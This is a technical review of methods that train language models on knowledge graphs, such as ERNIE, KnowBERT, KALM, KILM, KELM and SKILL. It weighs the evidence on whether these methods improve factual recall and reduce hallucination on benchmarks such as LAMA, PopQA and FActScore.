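# Training language models on knowledge graphs: what it does for factual recall and factual reliability

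## Knowledge graphs, language models and the measurement of factual accuracy

A knowledge graph is a database of facts in which named relations link entities such as people, places and works. It stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The triple (Dante, born in, Florence) records the birthplace of the poet Dante Alighieri. A drawing of the graph would show this triple as a line labelled "born in" from a point for Dante to a point for Florence. The term became common after 2012, when Google introduced a Knowledge Graph to support its search engine. Wikidata, a free graph that anyone can edit, supplies the facts for much of the research on language models.

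A language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. What it can state about Dante without looking anything up comes from its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. It has gaps and errors, and since 2019 researchers have tried to repair them by adding facts from graphs during training, an approach called knowledge injection. *Give Us the Facts* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods by whether the graph is used before, during or after the main training. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds methods that look facts up when the model answers or correct the finished text.

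### How a model learns a fact from text

Most language models train by predicting the next word. The model assigns a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

and training adjusts the weights so that real text becomes more probable. Each time the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" turns up, the adjustment makes "Florence" a little more likely after "Dante was born in". Other models, of which Google's BERT of 2018 is the best known, learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Either way the fact is a by-product of getting words right, and the training objective contains no term for truth. A false sentence that appears often shifts the weights just as a true one does. Perplexity measures success at next-word prediction: it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so that a perplexity of 10 means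 the model is as uncertain as if it faced ten equally likely words.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) examined what BERT had learned in this way. In one example, the larger version of BERT had to complete a sentence giving the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. It ranked Rome first and Florence second, each with a probability of roughly one in six, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. The model had evidently learned to associate Italian names with Italian cities but had learned little about Conti himself.

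Conti's birthplace is a long-tail fact, one that appears rarely in training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much this rarity affects accuracy. They ran entity linking, which matches a name in a text to the entity it refers to, over the training text of several models. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with ten such documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand.

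The count of relevant documents is rough, because a hand check found relevant information in only about 60% of them. Rare questions do not seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who had the source text did best on them. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once with the relevant documents and once without, and accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that having fewer relevant documents in the training data lowers accuracy.

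There is a statistical reason to expect all this. A birthplace or a birthday follows no rule that a model could infer from other facts, so only text that states it can teach it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the point into a bound. Let err be the share of a model's output that is false, and let err_iiv be the model's error rate when one uses its probabilities to sort valid statements from false ones. Then

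err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to false statements, which is tiny for birthdays because every correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. The term δ measures miscalibration, which should be small after pretraining, the main round of training on raw text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

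### Three causes of a wrong answer

If a model wrongly gives Rome as Conti's birthplace, its training text may never have stated where he was born, may have stated it only once or twice, too seldom for the model to learn it, or may have contained the false claim that he came from Rome. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates the last case with Thomas Edison, whom models call the sole inventor of the light bulb because popular histories do. The paper also lists contradictory sources and facts that have changed since training as causes of error.

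A graph helps with some of these causes more than others. If the text lacked a fact, a triple can supply it, provided the graph contains it. If the text stated the fact too seldom, the triple can be turned into ordinary sentences, a process called verbalisation, which makes it easy to repeat Conti's birthplace many times in different wordings. The case for graphs looks strongest here, because more web text is a poor substitute. Kandpal and colleagues found that separately collected corpora cover much the same facts to much the same degree. A learned falsehood is harder to correct, because the new sentence competes with every copy of the old one and ordinary next-word training does not mark the graph as more reliable. *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) also lists a failure that triples can do little about, in which the model misreads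 a question because it lacks context.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) complicates the middle case, in which a model fails to produce a fact that was in the text. It distinguishes facts that the model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to produce. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that point. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also usually answer each of four plain questions about it, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject.

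GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models tested, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. Rarity reduced recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

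If that holds generally, a triple that repeats what a large model has already stored should add little, unless the new wording makes the fact easier to reach. It may not, since Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Small models also store far less: Gemma 3 with one billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the same facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion version. Much of the research on knowledge injection has used small models. ERNIE, an early example, has 114 million parameters by Yang and colleagues' count. A gain at that size may come from adding facts that larger models already store.

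### Recall, precision and abstention

A model that lacks a fact can abstain, by declining to answer or stating that it does not know, instead of making a false statement. A false statement that the model presents as fact is a hallucination. Factual recall is the share of known facts that a model produces when asked for them. Factual precision is the share of its factual statements that are true.

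Recall and precision can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions about birthplaces, 45 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 40. Its recall is 45% and its precision is 75%. Its developers then train it to guess on those 40, and 5 of the guesses are right. Recall rises to 50%, but precision falls to 50%.

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise favours models that guess over models that abstain when unsure. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns none. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks work this way and so focus developers on the wrong thing. A model's score on such a test can rise after knowledge injection because it has learned facts or because it abstains less, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports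 correct, hallucinated and missing answers separately, which is better practice. Its questions cover both well-known and obscure entities. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the entities became more obscure, and in the general-knowledge part it was only 48% even for the best-known ones.

### What the main tests measure

Petroni and colleagues' LAMA test consists of sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". Its largest part covers 41 Wikidata relations, with up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written sentence pattern for each. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words, and the score is the share of facts for which it ranks the right word first. This score is usually called "precision at one", but it measures recall because the model always answers. The larger BERT model scored 32.3% on the Wikidata facts. A baseline that always picks the most common answer for the relation scored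 22.0%, so a large part of BERT's score requires no knowledge of the particular subject.

Petroni and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound, because a different wording might have produced the correct answer. The result can also be too high. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, collects evidence that BERT can guess answers from surface cues and that its accuracy drops steeply when testers add a negation or an irrelevant statement.

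In closed-book question answering, the model answers a question instead of filling in a missing word, and it has no documents or search. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, such as which building by William Van Alen in New York was the world's tallest brick building in 1930 (the Chrysler Building). NaturalQuestions uses questions that people typed into Google. The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one on a list of accepted answers. For a question about Dante's birthplace, the list that Kandpal and colleagues show contains "Florence", "City of Florence" and the broader answer "Italy".

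Question sets like NaturalQuestions mostly concern famous subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on entities of widely varying popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. Each question comes from a Wikidata triple put into a template, such as "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" (Sarajevo). A model's reply counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, so a reply that names several cities can pass.

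On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo with six billion parameters scored 15% and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The paper concluded that size helps mainly with popular facts. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2022, but the encoding rates that Calderon and colleagues report suggest that the obstacle has since changed. If a model is trained on Wikidata, testing it on PopQA or the Wikidata part of LAMA may use the same triples it was trained on. Such a test shows whether the model learned those triples, but it is weak evidence about other facts.

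*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the factual accuracy of longer texts. A model is prompted with "Tell me a bio of" and a name, such as Dante Alighieri. Annotators, or a language model in the automated version, break the biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, such as "Dante was born in Florence". They check each fact against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supports 18 of a biography's 30 atomic facts, the biography scores 60%. The model's score is the average over its biographies, excluding any it declined to write. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the method's assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself.

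The score measures precision but not recall, so a model does well if it declines the difficult names or writes only a few safe sentences. The 2023 version of ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and scored 58.3%, while the older InstructGPT declined 0.5% and scored 42.5%. Min and colleagues presume that abstention helped. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. For every model Min and colleagues tested, statements late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, a kind of error that short-answer tests cannot detect.

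Researchers who use knowledge graphs in training disagree about what a model needs. Some think it needs signals about entities, so that it can connect a name with the right person or place. Others think it needs the facts themselves, trained into its weights. A third group keeps the facts outside the model and trains it to look them up, an approach that goes back to the knowledge graph language model of 2019. The three groups also disagree about whether the measured gains come from the facts, how many facts a model can store and what storing them requires, whether it can use a memorised fact to answer a new question, and whether better recall makes its general output more reliable.

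## The view that models need signals about entities

The argument for entity signals is that ordinary text does not mark which words are names or what the names refer to. *ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a sentence saying that Bob Dylan wrote *Blowin' in the Wind* in 1962 and *Chronicles: Volume One* in 2004. A reader who knows that the first is a song and the second a book can tell that Dylan is both a songwriter and an author. A model that has rarely seen either title can tell only that somebody wrote two things. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (Rosset, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) argues that next-word prediction has a related weakness, because it teaches facts only as a by-product. On this view, marking the names during training should let a network of the same size learn more from the same text.

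### ERNIE and graph embeddings

A graph embedding assigns each entity and relation in a graph a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that simple arithmetic on the vectors roughly reproduces the triples. ERNIE uses a method called TransE. For every triple with subject h, relation r and object t, TransE adjusts the three vectors until

h + r ≈ t

The vector for Dante plus the vector for "born in" should therefore be close to the vector for Florence. This loses some information, because the equation pulls everyone born in Florence towards the same point. *KEPLER* (2019) reports a test in which TransE ranked the right entity first for only 17% of the Wikidata triples it had to complete, though there were some 4.6 million candidates.

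Zhang and colleagues started from BERT and continued its training on English Wikipedia. They matched the names in each sentence to Wikidata entities and discarded sentences with fewer than three. TransE, which they had run separately on about 24 million triples, supplied a vector of 100 numbers for each of five million entities, and these vectors stayed fixed. The lower six layers of ERNIE process words alone, as BERT does. In each of the upper six, a fusion step combines the vector w for the start of a name with the vector e for the linked entity:

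h = σ(W₁w + W₂e + b)

Here h is the combined vector; W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights; and σ is a non-linear function. The layer uses h to compute a new word vector and a new entity vector, and passes both on. Words that belong to no known entity go through the same step without the term for e.

ERNIE adds a training task because fusion alone does not force the model to use the entity vectors. The task hides 15% of the links between names and entities, and the model has to work out which entity belongs to which name. For another 5%, it replaces the linked entity with a random one, which teaches the model to cope with linking errors. The remaining links are unchanged. To save computation, the model chooses only among the entities in the same passage. In the Dylan sentence, it chooses among Dylan, the song and the book, which is much easier than saying where Dylan was born.

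The reported gains come from two kinds of task. In entity typing, the model identifies what sort of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as a person or an organisation. In relation classification, it identifies which relation a sentence expresses between two names. On the typing set Open Entity, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.6 for BERT to 75.6 for Zhang and colleagues' model. On the relation sets, it rose from 84.9 to 88.3 for FewRel and from 66.0 to 68.0 for TACRED. Removing either the entity vectors or the extra training task lowered the FewRel score to below 86, so the two seem to work only together.

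These improvements are real, but they do not concern factual recall, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. In both tasks, a model fine-tuned on labelled examples interprets a sentence it is given. A model can recognise that a sentence states a birthplace without being able to recall where anyone was born.

### KnowBERT and K-Adapter

ERNIE depends on a separate program to link names to entities. In *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019) built the linker into the model. Their model, KnowBERT, has an extra component near the top of BERT. This component scores up to 30 candidate entities for each possible name against the context, then adds a weighted average of their vectors to the text representation. The linker and the language model train together. Unusually for this kind of method, the version that uses Wikipedia draws its entity vectors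 from the text of entity descriptions rather than from a graph. Peters and colleagues had tried vectors derived from Wikidata relations, but these did not improve the results.

The KnowBERT paper tested recall by turning 90,000 Wikidata triples into sentences such as "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler" and hiding the subject or the object. The score was the mean reciprocal rank of the hidden word pieces, which is 1 if the model always ranks the right piece first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. BERT scored 0.09, KnowBERT with Wikipedia scored 0.26, and KnowBERT with only WordNet, a database of word meanings, scored 0.22. WordNet contains very little about who founded which company, so about three quarters of the gain over BERT was possible without the relevant facts. Further training on the same text does not explain the gain either, because the BERT baseline had received that too.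 Perhaps the WordNet model was better at predicting what kind of word fits the blank.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *K-Adapter*, worried that each new round of injection would overwrite the knowledge from earlier rounds. They froze the weights of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with 355 million parameters, and trained small add-on networks called adapters beside it. The adapter for facts has 42 million parameters. It learned to name the relation between two entities in 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences that had been matched to Wikidata triples. On Open Entity it raised the F1 score from 76.2 to 77.5. An adapter that had received no such training left the score at 76.2, so the extra parameters alone do not account for the gain. (Later researchers went further and replaced the injected facts with random ones.)

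Wang and colleagues did not report this control for LAMA. On its Wikidata facts, K-Adapter scored 29.1% and plain RoBERTa 27.1%, while the larger version of plain BERT scored 33.9% with the same list of candidate words. They suggest that RoBERTa's vocabulary, which breaks text into bytes, may explain the gap, and they leave BERT out of the rest of the comparison. *KEPLER* reports the same advantage for BERT and also gives the vocabulary as a possible cause. LAMA scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing a model with its own starting point. Even then, K-Adapter's two-point gain is modest next to the nearly seven-point difference between the starting models.

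### ERNIE and KnowBERT on a test of recall

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested ERNIE and KnowBERT on the factual parts of LAMA. They suspected that BERT often guesses from the sound of a name. For example, it gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor. They therefore built a harder version of the test, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"). It leaves out questions whose answer appears in the name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla, and questions about people whose first or last name suggests the right answer to BERT.

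On the original questions, BERT scored 29.2%, ERNIE 30.4% and KnowBERT 31.7%. On the harder version, BERT scored 20.2%, ERNIE 24.7% and KnowBERT 24.6%. ERNIE and KnowBERT have a larger advantage over BERT where the name is no help, as one would expect if entity signals help a model identify whom a question is about. KnowBERT has vectors for only about 470,000 entities, and its advantage should be greatest on questions about those. But on the original questions about them it tied with BERT at 32.0%, which fits that explanation less well.

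ERNIE's small gain is also uncertain. *KILM* (Xu, Namazifar and colleagues, 2023) reprints scores of 27.6% for ERNIE and 30.8% for BERT on LAMA's Wikidata facts. ERNIE and KnowBERT seem to have clearly helped with interpreting sentences about entities but done little for recall on LAMA.

Poerner and colleagues got better results from entity vectors with a simpler method. They took vectors for 2.7 million entities from Wikipedia2Vec, which computes them from Wikipedia's text and links, and fitted a single linear map from Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors to BERT's. They then applied the map to the entity vectors and inserted each result into the sentence before the entity's name. Without any further training, BERT's score rose to 36.2% on the original questions and 31.1% on the harder ones. Entity vectors can evidently give a model usable facts, but those facts are stored in a table outside the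 model, and BERT's own weights contain no more knowledge than before.

A table of this kind can also hurt performance in fields it does not cover. *KEPLER* reports that ERNIE and KnowBERT mostly did worse in biomedical relation classification than the plain models they started from. In one setting, ERNIE lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 56.2%. *KEPLER* proposes having the language model compute entity vectors from written descriptions instead of storing them in a table, and training the model on text and triples together. This raised recall of LAMA's Wikidata facts from 23.2% to 24.6%.

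### KALM

Rosset and colleagues wanted to give a model entity signals without adding layers. Their model, KALM, keeps GPT-2's architecture but changes the input and the training objective. A dictionary of about 1.4 million entities maps each name of up to four words to the most popular entity with that name. When a sentence mentions the United States, for example, the model receives a vector for the country alongside the ordinary word vectors. The dictionary ignores context, so it can pick the wrong entity, and Rosset and colleagues rely on the model to learn to handle these errors.

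During training, KALM predicts the next entity as well as the next word. The total loss is the usual word loss plus an entity loss weighted by α. The entity loss penalises the model unless its internal state is closer to the right entity's vector than to a wrong one's by a fixed margin. Half of the wrong entities are difficult ones, picked from the right entity's 100 nearest neighbours in a TransE embedding. KALM uses the graph's structure only for this selection. It never trains on a triple, so any fact it recalls comes from ordinary text.

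For comparison, the team trained its own GPT-2 models on the same 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The question-answering scores measure exact matches in closed-book tests, with a few example questions in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters in layers | Parameters in embeddings | LAMA, Wikidata facts | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 90M | 38M | 15.7% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
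| KALM base | 90M | 458M | 26.0% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 304M | 51M | 20.3% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| KALM large | 304M | 471M | 28.1% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 1.46B | 80M | 25.1% | 17.8% | 6.1% |

KALM's gains on LAMA's Wikidata facts are far larger than those of ERNIE, KnowBERT or K-Adapter, and they were measured against a well-matched baseline. But they do not extend to LAMA's Google-RE questions about people's births and deaths, where the smaller KALM scored 3.3% and its GPT-2 counterpart 4.0%. The smaller KALM beats the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the Wikidata facts but scores only a third as high on TriviaQA, so the LAMA result overstates how many more questions KALM can answer for a user.

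Rosset and colleagues compare models by the number of parameters in their layers, because looking up an entity vector takes almost no computing time. But the entity vectors are trainable and can store information. In total, the smaller KALM has about 548 million parameters and the larger GPT-2 has 355 million, yet the GPT-2 does better on both question sets. The claim that KALM stores more knowledge in the same network is therefore only partly supported, since some of the knowledge may be in the entity vectors.

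In an appendix, a small KALM with entity vectors at the input but no entity prediction scored 4.5% on TriviaQA. It achieved a little under half of the full model's gain, so both signals seem to contribute. Increasing model size soon helped more, as the team's GPT-2 with 17 billion parameters reached 42.3% on TriviaQA with no entity signals.

### KILM

Xu and colleagues moved the signal into the text itself. Their method, KILM, further trains BART, a model that takes in a damaged passage and outputs the repaired one. It uses Wikipedia, where hyperlinks show what many names refer to and most articles have a short description of their subject. After a linked name, KILM inserts the linked article's title and description between special markers, then hides them for BART to reconstruct. In an article about a comic book series starring the Joker, for example, BART must reconstruct the description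 "Fictional character throughout the DC Universe", which shows that the name refers to the character and not the series. BART also continues training on its original task, to preserve its other skills.

Xu and colleagues compared their model with plain BART and with a baseline called Merge. Merge was trained further on Wikipedia for the same number of steps as their model and was given the same descriptions, but as plain sentences of the form "X is Y". The comparison with Merge is more informative because the two models received the same information in different formats.

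The markers greatly improved entity disambiguation, which means working out which of several entities a name refers to. With no training for the task, the smaller BART averaged 42.7, Merge 30.9 and KILM 75.3, although the test used the same slot format as KILM's training. The markers showed no such advantage in recall. On LAMA's Wikidata facts, plain sentences did slightly better than marked ones, with BART scoring 22.1%, KILM 23.4% and Merge 25.0%. On the Google-RE facts, KILM lowered the score from 5.7% to 4.0%. Xu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's descriptions of people mostly give nationality and occupation, while Google-RE asks for dates and places of birth.

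On question answering with no examples in the prompt, the larger KILM scored 3.3 points below BART on TriviaQA and 1.6 points below it on NaturalQuestions. With one example, it outscored BART by 16.4% to 15.7% on TriviaQA and by 7.8% to 3.8% on NaturalQuestions. Xu and colleagues interpret this as KILM being better at learning from examples in the prompt. That seems right, since a model that had only stored more answers should also do better without examples. A longer training run on whole Wikipedia articles removed the deficit in the no-example setting but reduced recall of LAMA's Wikidata facts from 26.0% to 25.0%.

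A separate test, in which people judged longer outputs, supports the claim that KILM reduces hallucination. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BART, with and without KILM, on conversations about Wikipedia topics and did not show it the relevant articles. Judges compared the replies to 100 prompts from each of two test sets, with three judgments per comparison, and searched the internet to check the facts. They judged hallucination only in replies that contained checkable information. With KILM, the share of these replies without hallucination rose from 48.4% to 60.3% on familiar topics and from 46.6% to 58.8% on new ones, though the second difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

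This is closer to factual precision than to recall. The replies were about as informative as before, which counts in KILM's favour, though Xu and colleagues note that KILM sometimes avoids errors by including a bit less information. Roughly 40% of the informative replies still contained a hallucination. The judges did not assess Merge, so we don't know whether the markers mattered or whether the same descriptions in plain sentences would have worked as well.

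In a second test, the models had to add a phrase describing a person or organisation in a sentence. Judges again found fewer hallucinations with KILM, but plain BART produced the right kind of phrase in fewer than half of cases, compared with at least 90% for KILM. The comparison therefore reflects both accuracy and the ability to do the task, so the conversations are better evidence.

### Graph embeddings in later language models

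*Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (Nishat, Coletta and colleagues, 2025) returns to the original form of the idea, with graph embeddings as input. Its system, ALIGNed-LLM, is modeled on LLaVA, which answers questions about images by translating image features into the vector space of a language model. In ALIGNed-LLM, a small projection layer does the same with an entity's TransE embedding, and the system joins the result to the vectors for the words of the question. Training first adjusts only the projection layer, then adjusts it together with the language model's output layer.

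The baselines were the same language models fine-tuned on question-answer pairs from the graph, without embeddings. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the baseline and then for ALIGNed-LLM.

| Question set | TinyLlama 1.1B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 53.9 → 65.2 | 22.1 → 60.5 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| YAGO | 25.3 → 30.1 | 0.0 → 13.4 | 29.6 → 31.3 |
| Company ownership | 76.6 → 90.1 | 38.0 → 48.8 | 64.8 → 71.3 |
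| Mintaka | 38.9 → 40.2 | 55.2 → 56.8 | 57.6 → 63.0 |

YAGO is another general knowledge graph, and Mintaka contains harder questions that involve counting, comparing or joining several facts. Every score rose, but the most striking gains are the least trustworthy. The fine-tuned Mistral baseline answered none of the YAGO questions correctly, while the much smaller TinyLlama answered a quarter of them. Something probably went wrong with that baseline, which likely also explains the 38-point gain on Wikidata. Vicuna, the largest of the three models, answered four or five more of the 633 Wikidata questions correctly. All three models are small by 2025 standards, and a larger model may already have stored many of the general facts in these sets.

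The results on company ownership are more persuasive. The questions come from a large European central bank's anonymised graph, whose facts are unlikely to be in any model's training text. Many companies have almost the same name. In the paper's example, a fine-tuned model confuses BetaCorp, which controls another company, with that company's subsidiary Beta Corp Spa, while the embeddings let ALIGNed-LLM tell them apart. Entity signals should prevent this kind of error, and the gains on these questions range from 6.5 to 13.5 points.

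However, ALIGNed-LLM has a great advantage over its baselines because each question comes with the correct entity attached. The system never has to work out which BetaCorp a user means. In ordinary use, an entity linker would have to do this, and its mistakes would lower the scores. The embedding also adds a compressed extract of the graph to the model's input when it answers, so the scores do not measure parametric knowledge alone. Nishat and colleagues count this added input as a strength because new facts then require only new embeddings.

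## The view that facts should be trained into the weights

ALIGNed-LLM keeps its facts in a graph and gives the model an extract with every question. Other researchers want a model that can answer without the extract. Their argument is largely about long-tail facts, which a graph can supply and training can repeat as often as necessary. In a 2026 position paper, Wang and colleagues describe adding the required facts to the training data as the most direct way to make a model more knowledgeable.

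The approach also has practical advantages. A model with the facts in its weights needs no search system, table of entity vectors or entity linker when it answers, so each answer takes the same amount of computation as before. In its simplest form, the approach works with any graph, including a company's private one, because nobody has to find text that mentions the same entities. The approach still needs evidence that training puts the facts into the weights, and in a form that helps with users' questions.

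### KELM

A knowledge graph must be converted into sentences before a model can learn it from text. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) used a language model to do this for the whole of English Wikidata, about 45 million triples, in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*. They called the result the KELM corpus.

Agarwal and colleagues used T5, a Google model that takes in one text and produces another, to turn triples into sentences. Training it required triples paired with sentences that express them. To find these, they searched the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia article for sentences that mention the object of one of the entity's triples. For example, Wikidata lists Universal Pictures as the distributor of a German film about Anne Frank. A sentence in the film's article mentions Universal Pictures, so they trained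 T5 on that triple and sentence as a pair. The matching ignores the relation because there are too many ways to express one, so some of the sentences mention both entities without stating the fact. The procedure found sentences for 16 million triples, about 35% of the total.

This training caused T5 to invent facts. Wikipedia sentences usually give a person's occupation along with the dates of birth and death. When T5 received only the dates for Neff Maiava, a professional wrestler from American Samoa, it added an occupation anyway, describing him as an Albanian actor. Models trained on the resulting corpus, which was meant to make them more accurate, would have learned errors like this one.

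Agarwal and colleagues took three steps against such inventions. First, they trained T5 a little further on WebNLG, a small dataset whose sentences state exactly what the triples contain. Second, they gave the model as many as five triples about the same subject at once, choosing relations that often appear together in Wikipedia sentences, so that it had fewer missing details to invent. For example, three triples about *To Kill a Mockingbird* became a single sentence about Harper Lee's Pulitzer Prize of 1961. Third, they used a BERT model trained on human ratings of other generated sentences to score how faithfully each sentence reflected its triples, and discarded the lowest-scoring 1%. The BERT model's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings that were not used in its training.

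The resulting corpus has about 18 million sentences. Annotators rated the output for 200 groups of triples at an average of 4.36 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.60 for fluency. A version without the WebNLG training scored only 2.73 for faithfulness, which suggests that the extra training helped a great deal, though that score comes from a single annotator. The 4.36 average also implies that a fair number of sentences omitted or added information, and a filter that removes 1% cannot have caught them all.

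The team tested the corpus with REALM, another Google model, which searches a collection of documents and reads the best matches before answering. They grouped the sentences by subject into 5.7 million short documents and put these in REALM's collection, either alongside Wikipedia or in place of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The questions in WebQuestions come from Google's search suggestions, and their answers are in Freebase, an older knowledge graph.

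| Documents REALM could search | LAMA, Wikidata facts | LAMA, Google-RE | NaturalQuestions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 68.2 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| Wikipedia and raw triples | 68.8 | 76.3 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Wikipedia and KELM sentences | 69.1 | 80.3 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| KELM sentences only | 57.8 | 62.8 | 22.6 | 41.2 |

Adding the KELM sentences to Wikipedia raised every score, most of all on the Google-RE questions about births and deaths, and helped more than adding the raw triples. These are good gains for a corpus with about a seventh as many words as Wikipedia.

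However, the result is not evidence about parametric knowledge, because the KELM sentences changed only the documents that REALM could consult. REALM learned by filling in hidden words in news articles, and those articles stayed the same throughout. When the KELM sentences replaced Wikipedia, accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell from 38.8% to 22.6%, so the answers evidently depended on the documents available. The paper's title and conclusion describe the sentences as pretraining data, which makes the result easy to misread. The abstract also mentions reduced toxicity, but the paper includes no test of it.

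### SKILL

In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that KELM had left open. They trained T5 on the KELM sentences and, in separate runs, on the raw triples behind them, then tested the models without giving them anything to look up. Their version of the corpus has 15.6 million sentences and 35.7 million triples.

Each training example hides the subject or the object, and the model has to restore it. The triple (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or) becomes "Pulp Fiction, award received, ___", and the KELM sentence becomes a statement that Quentin Tarantino won the ___ in 1994 for *Pulp Fiction*. The relation is never hidden, because a program could not reliably find the words that express it in a sentence. Half of the training examples come from the graph and half from C4, Google's large collection of web text, so that the model keeps its ability to handle ordinary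 language.

The models trained on the graph were also trained on web text from C4, so any gain might come from the web text. Moiseev and colleagues therefore trained a control on C4 alone for half as many steps, which gave it the same amount of web text as the other models. This rules out the web text as an explanation, but not the other models' longer training.

All the models were then trained on example questions from each test before answering closed-book. Two of the tests suit the method well. FreebaseQA consists of trivia questions matched to Freebase triples, most of which Wikidata has since imported, and WikiHop's questions come from Wikidata triples. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

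| T5 size | Extra training | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | None | 27.6 | 18.4 | 22.9 | 25.5 |
| 250M | Web text | 28.3 | 19.4 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| 250M | Web text and triples | 28.4 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 250M | Web text and KELM | 28.2 | 19.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| 800M | None | 32.9 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 27.2 |
| 800M | Web text | 34.0 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 28.2 |
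| 800M | Web text and triples | 35.3 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 27.9 |
| 800M | Web text and KELM | 34.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 28.6 |
| 11B | None | 45.0 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 32.3 |
| 11B | Web text | 44.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 31.1 |
| 11B | Web text and triples | 47.3 | 27.7 | 43.5 | 32.7 |
| 11B | Web text and KELM | 45.9 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

The models trained on triples beat their controls at every size on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, although the smallest one led by less than 0.1 points on FreebaseQA. Moiseev and colleagues found no significant improvement on the full TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, and the 800-million-parameter model did slightly worse than its control on both.

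They attribute this to a mismatch between the questions and the graph. For example, TriviaQA includes a question about who joked about bombing Russia during a microphone test in 1984 (Ronald Reagan), and Wikidata has no triple for that. To check, they also scored the models on only the questions whose answer Wikidata links to an entity in the question. The explanation fits the two smaller models, which gained more over the control on these questions than on the full set. It fits the largest model less well, since on TriviaQA that model gained 2.0 points over its control on the matching questions and 2.6 points on the full set.

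Triples and KELM sentences produced similar scores, with the triples usually a little ahead on the two graph-based tests. Turning triples into sentences seems to add little if the model will later be trained on example questions. This is convenient for anyone with a large private graph, because using raw triples avoids the need for a text generator, which might invent facts.

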